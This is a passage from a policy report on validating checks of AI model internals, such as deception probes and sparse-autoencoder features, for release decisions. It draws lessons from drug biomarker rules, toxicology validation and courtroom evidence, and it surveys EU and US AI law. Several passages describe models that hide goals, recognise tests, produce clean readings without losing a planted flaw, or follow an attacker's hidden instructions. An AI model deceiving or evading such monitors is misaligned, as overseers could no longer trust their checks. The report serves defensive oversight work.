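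The developer should also log every run of every check, including runs on abandoned snapshots. Each entry should record the exact version of the model and the check, the threshold, the result, and what staff changed afterwards. Without this log, nobody can tell whether a model passed on its first run or after four failures. Anthropic aims to have centralised records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, mainly to detect security threats and misconduct by people or models. The same records could show how many times Anthropic tested a model before it passed.

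Validation should expire on a set date, or sooner if the developer changes the base model, trains the model further or alters the check. Tsatsos's results suggest that a probe may still work after further training on the same base, so a quick retest with a new threshold could be enough instead of a full validation. For SAE features, the developer should also look again at the passages that activate them.

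A separate team can test the whole process, including whether an alarm reaches the person who decides on the release, by adding a model with a known flaw to the ordinary snapshots without telling the assessors. Anthropic has run a similar test on part of its process by attacking its monitoring of reinforcement learning. A correction to the *Alignment Risk Update* clarified that this exercise covered one key component, not the full system.

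A check might detect traces of how the team planted a flaw rather than the flaw itself. Nutter and colleagues note that the usual shortcut, training a finished model on synthetic documents, leaves traces that interpretability tools can detect. Their alternative is to train the flaw into the base model and add the resulting change in weights to the finished one. This did much less damage to the model's other beliefs and preferences. The same change can also be added to later snapshots, so a developer could retest its checks as training continues without having to train the flaw in again. But this method doesn't always plant the flaw as strongly. On Llama-3.3-70B, the average score for showing the intended behaviour was 42.5 out of 100, compared with 74.6 for the usual method.

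Independent evaluators could hold the reserved checks and plant the flaws, which would remove the developer's temptation to look at the results early. METR worked from the company's own report, but these evaluators would also need access to the model's activations and the log. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who pays the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

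Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one customers get. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights. An evaluator could use a tool like this to tell whether a developer had replaced the tested snapshot with a later one.

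## How drug, chemical-safety and court rules admit new measurements

Drug regulators, toxicologists and judges have decided for decades whether new measurements are good enough to act on. A drug company may want to use bone density to show that a medicine works, because waiting for patients to break bones takes much longer. A chemical company may want to test a product on cells instead of mice. In court, a lawyer may want a jury to rely on a little-known laboratory technique. The rules differ, but all require whoever wants to use the measurement to show that it suits the particular decision.

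### How the FDA qualifies a biomarker

A biomarker is a measurable characteristic of the body, such as blood pressure or the level of a protein, that indicates disease or the effect of a treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can qualify a biomarker for a stated purpose, and any drug company may then use it for that purpose without having to justify it again. FDA's *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), a nonbinding draft guidance, describes the evidence the agency expects.

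The applicant first explains what existing tools can't do and what the new one would add. It then states a single context of use, which covers the type of biomarker, the decision it will inform, the stage of drug development and the people or animals it applies to. For example, the use might be detecting liver damage from a drug in early trials on healthy adults. Qualification for that use wouldn't allow a company to cite the same biomarker as proof that a drug cures liver disease.

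Next, the applicant sets out the benefits and risks of relying on the biomarker, including the harm from each kind of mistake. If a safety biomarker misses early signs of poisoning, people in the trial may suffer serious reactions, while a false alarm may lead the company to abandon a drug that would have helped many patients. The FDA suggests reducing both risks by using the biomarker alongside existing safety monitoring. An AI developer takes a similar precaution when it lets a check on a model's internals pause a release but not block it outright.

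The balance of benefits and risks determines how strong the evidence has to be, and the evidence has two parts. Analytical validation shows that the test measures the biomarker accurately and gives the same result when repeated. It covers the whole procedure, from sample storage to software version. Clinical validation shows, preferably with data from several independent sources, that the biomarker relates to an outcome that matters, such as how patients feel or whether they survive.

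A biomarker can pass analytical validation and fail clinical validation, because a laboratory can measure a protein accurately even if the protein has nothing to do with the disease. A check on a model's internals can fail either one. The evaluation-awareness probes whose scores depended almost entirely on the wording of a prompt would have failed analytical validation. A probe that gives consistent scores but detects exam format rather than what it is meant to detect would pass analytical validation but fail the equivalent of clinical validation.

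The FDA sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum false-positive rate. It expects applicants to fix the cutoff before they validate the test and, where possible, to write their analysis plan before they see the results. It also accepts that the reference standard may be poor. Doctors usually detect kidney damage from drugs by measuring creatinine in the blood, but this misses some damage, and creatinine can rise for other reasons. A new marker that disagrees with creatinine may therefore be right, and in such cases the agency considers all the available evidence. Model organisms, which are AI models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, are a similarly imperfect reference for hidden flaws in other AI models.

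Applicants that don't have enough data can start with a modest use. FDA gives the example of a biomarker that companies first use to choose doses and later, once there is more evidence, to judge whether a drug works. Duke-Margolis' *Preliminary Policy Roadmap* (2026) lists this move from supportive to decision-critical use as a recurring difficulty in the field. A developer could do the same with a check on a model's internals. If staff first use the check only to prompt investigations and record how each one ends, they will learn how often its alarms are right before it can delay a release.

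### Eleven biomarkers since 2007

The FDA has run its qualification program since 2007. By May 2026 it had qualified 11 biomarkers, according to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*. Five assess safety, and only one can stand in for a clinical outcome in a trial. The agency qualified three in late 2025, after qualifying none for seven years.

To get a biomarker qualified, applicants send the FDA a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence. The FDA aims to review these within three, six and ten months, but the median review of a plan took 14 months, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Data-Driven Insights*. Applicants had already spent a median of 31 months preparing the plan, or 47 months if the biomarker was meant to replace a clinical outcome. PathAI, which makes an AI tool for reading liver biopsies, needed more than five years.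 Its former chief scientific officer attributed part of the delay to not knowing what the agency would accept as validation. In Europe, 13 of the 86 biomarker procedures that the European Medicines Agency began between 2008 and 2020 led to qualification.

Bone density is the one biomarker that can replace a clinical outcome, and validating it took 12 years, even though doctors had measured it routinely since the 1980s and companies had recorded it in nearly every osteoporosis trial. According to IFP's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a small group of academics spent about five years gathering and analysing the data. Companies were generally willing to share it, but it had many owners, and legal work slowed each transfer. The FDA's qualification process took most of the remaining time. The group pooled data on more than 150,000 patients from 50 trials. Treatments that raised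 density more also tended to prevent more fractures. For both spinal and other fractures, at least one measure of density accounted for more than 65% of the variation in the treatments' effect on fractures (R² above 0.65).

The approved use is still narrow. Under FDA (2025), companies may use the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months, measured with a particular type of X-ray scan, in late-stage trials on post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture.

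One reason for caution was a trial in which fluoride increased bone density but didn't reduce fractures. Later research showed that fluoride changes bone chemistry, making bone denser but more brittle. IFP considers this an exceptional case, because almost all other osteoporosis drugs work through the cells that build and break down bone. But it shows that the value of a good reading can depend on what produced it. Similarly, a model could learn to produce clean readings without losing its flaw.

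### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known warning about internal signs comes from heart medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats, called ventricular premature beats, were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, which seemed likely to save lives. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a pilot study of 500 patients was too small to test this. The full trial began enrolling patients in June 1987.

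The patients had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave them encainide, flecainide or moricizine and recorded their heart rhythm. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had started this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. The researchers then randomly assigned only those patients to the drug or a placebo for the main comparison, so everyone who received a drug in it had already shown the improvement doctors hoped for.

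The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrests that patients survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Clinician's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The drugs also increased deaths from other heart problems (17, compared with 5 on placebo), and nobody could explain why. Less serious events such as fainting were about equally common in both groups, so doctors got no warning from them.

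The researchers continued with moricizine, which had not yet shown the same harm. They stopped that trial early too, because too many patients died during the first 14 days of treatment. Among patients in the long-term phase, 49 on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest caused by arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) quotes the investigators' conclusion that this use of the drug was "not only ineffective but also harmful".

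The extra heartbeats may still have been a good sign of which patients were in danger, but the trial showed that suppressing them with these drugs increased that danger. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that replaces the outcome patients care about. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that correlation with that outcome isn't enough, because a surrogate must also predict how the outcome will change after treatment.

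A developer that uses an internal check to pick out suspicious models needs to know only how often the check flags flawed models and how often it flags sound ones. If the developer then retrains a flagged model and takes a clean result on the same check as proof that the retraining worked, it is using the check as a surrogate endpoint. The original error rates provide very little evidence of whether the check is reliable for that purpose.

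Researchers could validate the check for the second use by taking many models with known flaws, repairing them by different methods, and measuring both the flaw and the check's reading before and after each repair. Each repair method is comparable to one of the 50 osteoporosis trials. Thousands of responses from a single repaired model would not show whether the check can be trusted after a different kind of repair.

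### Approval before the evidence is complete

Patients with a fatal disease often can't wait for a surrogate to be fully validated. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition if it affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". Many cancer drugs have been approved this way because they shrank tumours, an effect doctors can observe long before they know whether patients live longer.

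The company must then complete a confirmatory trial. Under FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), another draft, the company reports its progress about every 180 days, and the drug's label has to state that the benefit is uncertain. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently. If no adequate confirmatory trial is feasible, the FDA should not consider accelerated approval. Under FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the agency generally intends to require the trial to begin enrolling patients before approval, partly because recruiting becomes harder once the drug is on sale.

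Congress gave the FDA some of these powers after confirmatory trials fell behind. In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, half of which became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. They also cite an estimate that cancer patients had gained 263,000 years of life from early access by 2022. But in 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm on evidence so uncertain that three of its advisers resigned. In *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), Arnold & Porter sees signs that the FDA is becoming stricter, since in the new draft the agency prefers clinical outcomes to surrogates whenever they are feasible.

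Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts weak evidence because the patients who take the risk are seriously ill and have few other treatments, and because it can withdraw the drug. Many of the people a flawed AI model could harm would gain nothing from an earlier release, so accelerated approval does not justify releasing a model because of a promising but unproven internal reading.

The obligation to follow up is more useful to a developer than the lower standard of evidence. If a developer holds a release because of an unconfirmed alarm, it should already know which tests could confirm or refute the alarm and when they will finish. Otherwise the hold could become a veto because nobody knows how to end it.

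### Replacing tests on animals

In toxicology, many laboratories will use the same method on chemicals that nobody has tested before. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines for such tests. If a laboratory follows one of them and meets the OECD's quality standards, regulators in the other member countries accept its data. If a guideline described a method that worked only in its inventor's laboratory, regulators in many countries would therefore accept unreliable data.

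The OECD's Guidance Document 34, from 2005, defines validation as establishing that a method is reliable and relevant for a particular purpose. A reliable method gives similar results when one laboratory repeats it and when other laboratories use it. A relevant method measures something meaningful for the harm in question. The developers write a detailed protocol and explain the method's scientific basis. Several laboratories then test the same set of reference chemicals, preferably under code numbers so staff don't know which ones are toxic. The developers compare the results with existing knowledge of those chemicals and give independent experts access to all the data.

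AI researchers rarely do anything like this with internal checks. In auditing games, different teams look for a planted flaw, but each team can choose its own methods, so the games don't show whether two teams following the same protocol would get the same answer. The deception probe caught far fewer deceptive responses when another team set its threshold differently. A trial in several laboratories would probably have exposed the ambiguity in the threshold before anyone relied on the original results.

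In 2024, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods, a committee of US federal agencies, published a framework for new approach methodologies, which include computer models and tests on cells. It replaced criteria from 1997. The framework starts from the context of use, as the FDA does with biomarkers. Developers then show that their method is relevant to human biology, describe its technical performance, and make their data available for independent review. The studies have to fit the method's intended use, so the amount of testing across laboratories can vary.

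The framework also puts less weight on agreement with animal tests. A mouse test can be a poor predictor of what a chemical does to people, so a new method that disagrees with it might be more accurate. AI developers should be similarly careful about judging an internal check by how well it agrees with behavioural tests, since the check's main purpose is to find what those tests miss. But they then need other evidence that the check is right when the two disagree. Toxicologists can sometimes get such evidence from data on people who have already been exposed to a chemical.

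OECD Guideline 497, adopted in 2021, combines imperfect tests to identify chemicals that may cause skin allergies. One of its approaches uses three tests, each measuring a different step in the development of an allergy: whether the chemical binds to proteins, whether it activates skin cells and whether it activates immune cells. If two tests agree, their result decides whether the chemical counts as a hazard. Because the tests examine different biological steps, their agreement is more informative than agreement between a probe and an NLA that both read the same activations.

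### Expert evidence in American courts

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. For much of the 20th century, many judges admitted a scientific technique only if specialists in the field generally accepted it. That rule came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court excluded the results of a lie detector based on blood pressure.

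The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Judges now consider several factors:

- whether people can test the theory or technique, and have done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it
- its known or potential error rate, and whether any standards control how people use it
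- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

A technique doesn't have to satisfy every factor, but the evidence has to fit the question in the case. The court gave the example of an expert on the phases of the moon, who could help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark. The expert couldn't help them decide whether someone was likely to have behaved irrationally that night, unless there was scientific support for a link between the moon and behavior. An error rate also has to fit the question. A deception probe's 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chats would be of little use for interpreting an alarm during a simulated hacking task.

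Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has stated explicitly that the party offering an expert must show that four conditions are more likely than not met. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The committee that drafted the amendment thought too many judges had been leaving juries to decide whether the facts or data were sufficient and whether the methods had been reliably applied.

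The fourth condition would matter most for evidence from inside a model. A researcher might reliably show that an SAE feature labelled "deception" was active, but concluding from this that the model intended to deceive its user would go well beyond the measurement.

"More likely than not" refers here to whether the evidence meets these conditions, not to whether the expert is right about the case. A jury can still reject evidence that a judge has properly admitted. Similarly, a safety team could reasonably discuss a reading of a model's internals long before letting it determine the outcome.

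Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might avoid it by presenting a program's output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would prevent this. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the judge would have to find that the output meets Rule 702's four conditions if a witness's testimony giving the same opinion would have to meet them. Basic scientific instruments would be exempt. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the federal advisory committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed, and that the public could comment until February 2026. The rule would cover, for example, an AI diagnostic report that a patient offers to show that a doctor missed a disease.

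The proposed rule is not in force. After meeting in May 2026, the committee decided to gather more opinions and planned a small conference for the fall, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Bar Association had called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

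### What each regime demands, and the limits of the comparison

| Regime | What the applicant must show | Who decides | What can happen if the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA biomarker qualification | Reliable measurement, and a link to an outcome that matters, for one stated use | The FDA | The applicant can seek a narrower use first |
| FDA accelerated approval | An effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | The FDA | The FDA withdraws approval if the confirmatory trial fails |
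| OECD Guidance Document 34 | Similar results within and between laboratories, and relevance to the harm | Member countries, after expert review | Developers do more studies or limit the method to certain chemicals |
| US framework for new approach methodologies | Fitness for a stated purpose, relevance to human biology and sound technical performance | The agency that will use the results | The agency can ask for more evidence or accept a narrower use |
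| Rule 702 | Sufficient data, a reliable method and a reliable application of it | The judge | The jury doesn't hear the opinion |

In all five regimes, someone other than the party that wants to use a measurement makes the final decision on whether to accept it. AI companies currently choose, run and interpret their own checks on model internals.

Developers could copy that separation of roles fairly easily, but producing the evidence would be much harder. The bone-density researchers had 50 trials and toxicologists can test hundreds of chemicals, whereas each AI company has only a few independently trained frontier models. AI models also change too quickly for slow validation. If validating a probe took even three years, the model it was built for would probably be obsolete, whereas the 12-year study of hip bones was still useful when it ended because hip bones are much the same now as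 in 2013.

Unlike a bone or a chemical, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently, or may have learned in training to produce readings that show no problem. Patients can respond to believing that they have received a drug, but researchers control for this by giving some of them a placebo.

The hardest difference to overcome is that drug trials end in outcomes people can count, such as fractures and deaths, while nobody can count a model's hidden intentions. Mukundan and colleagues describe a medical AI system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Researchers could validate it because the disease has visible signs and eye specialists could label the photographs. The same paper shows that if two explanations predict all the same observations, collecting more of those observations can't determine which is true. A model with a secret goal and one that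 is playing a role may produce the same text and probe scores, so to tell them apart, researchers would need a test in which the two should behave differently.

AI researchers have some advantages over medical researchers. They can record a model's activations exactly, copy the model as often as they like, and repeat an experiment with one detail changed. The heart trial took nearly two years to show that the drugs were killing some of its patients. An AI laboratory could plant a flaw in a model, try ten ways of removing it, and find out within weeks which ones improved the measurement without removing the flaw, although the result would apply most directly to planted flaws.

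## What AI laws and codes require of evidence from inside a model

Neither the EU's AI law nor the new state laws in California and New York require a developer to examine a model's internals before releasing it. EU rules come closest to giving internal evidence a legal role, since they set general standards for valid tests, mention access to activations, and let the European Commission keep a model off the market in some circumstances. The American laws mostly require developers to publish what they do.

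### The EU's duties for the most advanced models

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute) requires developers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

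Article 55 doesn't name any protocols. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other adequate means.

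### What makes a test valid

Under the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the full evaluations before release must have three properties. Some of the probes described earlier would have trouble with each of them:

- **Internal validity** means that the results are accurate within the test and free of methodological flaws. Developers can show this with large enough samples, for example, or by controlling for confounding variables. The probe that detected exam format lacks it.
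- **External validity** means that the results are a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A false-positive rate measured only on ordinary chats has little of it.
- **Reproducibility** means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The deception probe with the ambiguous threshold fell short here.

The Commission could use these definitions to question a badly validated probe. But they don't specify a maximum error rate or how many flawed models a developer must test a check on. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing and model organisms, but not probes, sparse autoencoders or NLAs.

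Developers must also run lighter tests throughout development, and these don't have to meet the full standard. If the results are worrying, developers test more widely or repeat the whole assessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests running such tests after each doubling of effective computing power, after each later phase of training, and before new teams get access.

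An internal check that only prompts an investigation fits easily into this lighter category. If the developer also wants to cite the check as part of its full evaluation before release, the check has to meet the higher standard.

### Who can see activations

The Code requires developers to give both their own evaluation teams and independent outside evaluators adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate, access to model activations". Developers must involve outside evaluators before release unless the new model is about as safe as an earlier one or no qualified evaluator is available. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

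The words "as appropriate" give developers a lot of discretion. A company could reasonably argue that someone testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons needs only the model's answers. The argument is weaker for loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory must assess, because the Code's definition of that risk includes deception and misalignment. The Code gives outside evaluators access after release to the model, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, but doesn't mention activations.

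Wider access makes it harder to keep a model secure. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. They also discuss how to protect evaluators and the developer's proprietary data during remote evaluations.

The Commission can demand more than the Code offers. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer complies, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the Commission can request, which may include the weights and permission to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". That wording appears to cover reading activations and steering. The regulation entered into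 force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can also make a developer turn off logging of what the evaluators do. This would help an outside evaluator run a reserved check without revealing it to the company.

### Who can stop a release in the EU

The Code leaves the first decision to the developer, which must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do and may also include what it tends to do. The developer must then add a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been, so a poorly validated check would justify a wider margin.

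The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict or withhold the model, reduce the risks and assess them again. But the developer writes its own criteria, and the Code does not make any particular internal reading a reason to pause.

Developers don't need official approval to release a model. By the time they release it, they send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining their assessment. In some cases they can send the full version up to 15 business days later.

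The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In urgent cases, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act.

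An unconfirmed internal alarm probably wouldn't be enough for such an order. An NLA's sentence about a motive is hard to call "substantiated" until other evidence supports it, and a flaw in a model doesn't by itself mean that the developer broke the law. But a developer that ignored the alarm might break the law, because it has a duty to assess systemic risks. The Commission could more easily use an alarm as a reason to demand access and investigate.

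It has few people to do this work. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting had called for an AI safety unit of 100 in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Enforcement is at an early stage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

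### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. The framework must describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (quoted by METR from the law). SB 53 sets no standard of its own for a valid test.

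Developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to show those evaluators the model's activations. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no state body has to approve a release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that ban and largely follows California's approach, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

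A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order doesn't repeal those laws or set a standard for testing models. Federal officials can still affect when a model is released, as they did when OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 during their security review.

| Rules | Do they mention internals? | Do they set a standard of validity? | Can outside evaluators see activations? | Can an authority stop a release? |
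|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, including activations | Yes, in general terms | Where "appropriate" | No, the developer decides |
| EU AI Act and 2026 regulation | Yes, weights and "system state" | Only "state of the art" protocols | Yes, if the Commission appoints them and requests that access | Yes, under certain conditions |
| California's SB 53 | Not as safety evidence | No | Only if the developer agrees | It has no approval step |
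| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not as safety evidence | No | Only if the developer agrees | It has no approval step |

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that governments shouldn't mandate scans of a model's internals yet, though he hopes they will become routine. He thought the methods were so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies. He preferred a rule that made companies disclose their safety practices.

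### Official guidance on validating tests

Government guidance covers testing a model's outputs in much more detail than testing its internals. Under the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organisations should show that a system is valid and reliable and document how far their results apply elsewhere. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft guide in January 2026 on running and reporting automated benchmarks.

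The UK's AISI has released HiBayES, a statistical method for analysing related test results, such as those from repeated attempts at the same task. A developer could use such a method to measure a probe's error rates on many responses from one model. But neither the benchmark guide nor HiBayES covers how to show that a feature labelled "deception" detects deception.

The EU could fill this gap without a new law. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance as the science develops, and the office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently.

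### A survey of 21 instruments

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs, an AI research company, published a survey of 21 laws, codes and other governance documents. For each one, they compared the access needed to verify its safety claims with the access outside evaluators usually get under voluntary agreements. They concluded that every document had at least one kind of claim that needed more access than evaluators usually get. Singapore's AI Verify came closest to avoiding this gap because it tests specific properties such as robustness and bias.

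The survey's main argument, that behavioural tests can't prove a model has no hidden objectives, is correct, but the survey overstates what some laws require. For example, its ratings treat SB 53 as presuming such proof, but the law requires developers to describe and report on how they assess catastrophic risks. The evidence SB 53 requires may be too weak for the law's purpose, but a developer can comply without proving that its model has no hidden objectives.

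Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings depend partly on judgement and that they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. The Code of Practice was not one of the four, and they rated it as relying on behavioural access alone, although it explicitly mentions activations. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. The survey came out before the Commission adopted its July regulation, so it doesn't reflect the deeper access that EU evaluators can now request.

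Better access wouldn't make an unreliable check reliable, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that current interpretability methods can't close the gap alone. They propose voluntary trials in which outside evaluators try to reproduce a developer's internal findings on secure computers. Minimum scores would be fixed beforehand, and the evaluators would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think that if such evidence can't be made reproducible, governments should ask developers to support narrower claims.

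### When a developer overrides an alarm

A signatory of the Code can release a model even if a check on its internals flags a problem, as long as the signatory still judges the risks acceptable. Suppose a probe for deception flags a model, and staff decide that the probe was reacting to fiction in the test conversations. The signatory must include the result in its Model Report if the probe was part of the evaluation and the result is relevant to a systemic risk. It also has to justify its decision in detail, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed.

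The AI Office can ask for more examples from the evaluation, and the Commission can request access to the model to repeat the test. The developer must keep its evaluation records for at least 10 years after release. If it later finds evidence that seriously undermines its reasons for releasing the model, it must update the report. The public may see only a summary.

Under California's SB 53, an alarm during a test normally wouldn't count as a reportable incident. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that privately considered an alarm credible but told the public there were no warning signs could face a penalty.

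A recorded alarm could also become evidence in court if the model later hurt someone. In an American negligence case, the injured person could use it to argue that the harm was foreseeable. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software released after December 9, 2026, and allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence. Companies can generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would be harder to argue if the company's own check had flagged it. Records of a careful investigation that found an innocent explanation would help the company.

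Developers have a reason not to run internal checks at all, because the checks could create such evidence. The Code limits this by requiring evaluations that are at least state of the art, but developers can plausibly leave out internal checks until someone establishes that they are part of the state of the art.

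## How to write the release rule and act on an alarm

EU rules leave developers to write their own release criteria, and no major developer has published a criterion for handling a worrying result from a check on a model's internals. Researchers have proposed parts of such a rule, including numerical pass marks and a requirement to block a release if a test hasn't run. Most of these proposals need changes before a developer could use them to act on an alarm.

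### Published pass marks

The most specific proposal is a pilot scheme from Seth and Sankarapu, whose survey of AI laws came up earlier. The developer first makes a claim that someone else can test, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It then supports the claim with three kinds of evidence:

- A linear probe picks out the prompts that call for a refusal, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
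- Disabling the parts of the model that the developer holds responsible (ablation) changes the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- The probe's direction, or those parts, became more important during safety training.

An independent body sets these minimums beforehand, and the developer can agree to make them stricter but not looser. An outside verifier repeats the work on a secure computer, within a fixed compute limit such as one day on a single H100 chip, and publishes the result even if the attempt fails.

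A release rule should copy the scheme's independent minimums and its promise to publish. The scheme's numbers are harder to reuse because it certifies a behaviour the developer wants. If the evidence falls short, the developer has failed to prove that its model refuses, which is different from finding a sign that the model is dangerous.

The AUROC minimum also rests on one study of a different behaviour, because Seth and Sankarapu based it on the Goldowsky-Dill results for deception probes. And as the earlier examples showed, an AUROC doesn't determine a threshold or an error rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested what happens when someone has to choose a threshold. A detector of high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957, but caught only 64% of them when set to allow at most 5% false alarms. Another detector, which predicted whether a small Qwen agent would obey an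 attacker's hidden instructions, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases at the 5% setting. In an exploratory test on a third task, choosing by AUROC would have kept the worse detector, because a new training method lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of cases caught from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms.

Recent tests also confirm that a high AUROC often doesn't carry over to harder prompts. The five probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) scored at least 0.996 on a broad test of harmful requests. On 70 pairs of similar harmless and harmful requests, they scored between 0.70 and 0.86, and each wrongly flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. Sometimes a probe still ranks requests well on new material, but its threshold no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), moving a probe to a new subject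 area lowered its average AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.943, but in some of the worst cases a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one area produced 26 to 31% in another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) also compares intended and actual false-alarm rates, for jailbreak detectors. A release rule should therefore state the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, measured on the kind of conversation that the audit contains.

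The ablation minimum lacks a control, which matters because disabling almost any large part of a model might change how often it refuses. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) has a better test, in which a model counts as using a representation only if changing it has a larger effect than the strongest matched control. The test gives no verdict unless more than 80% of the required evidence is available. The comparison before and after training is of little use for an alarm, since a flaw that arose in pretraining is just as dangerous.

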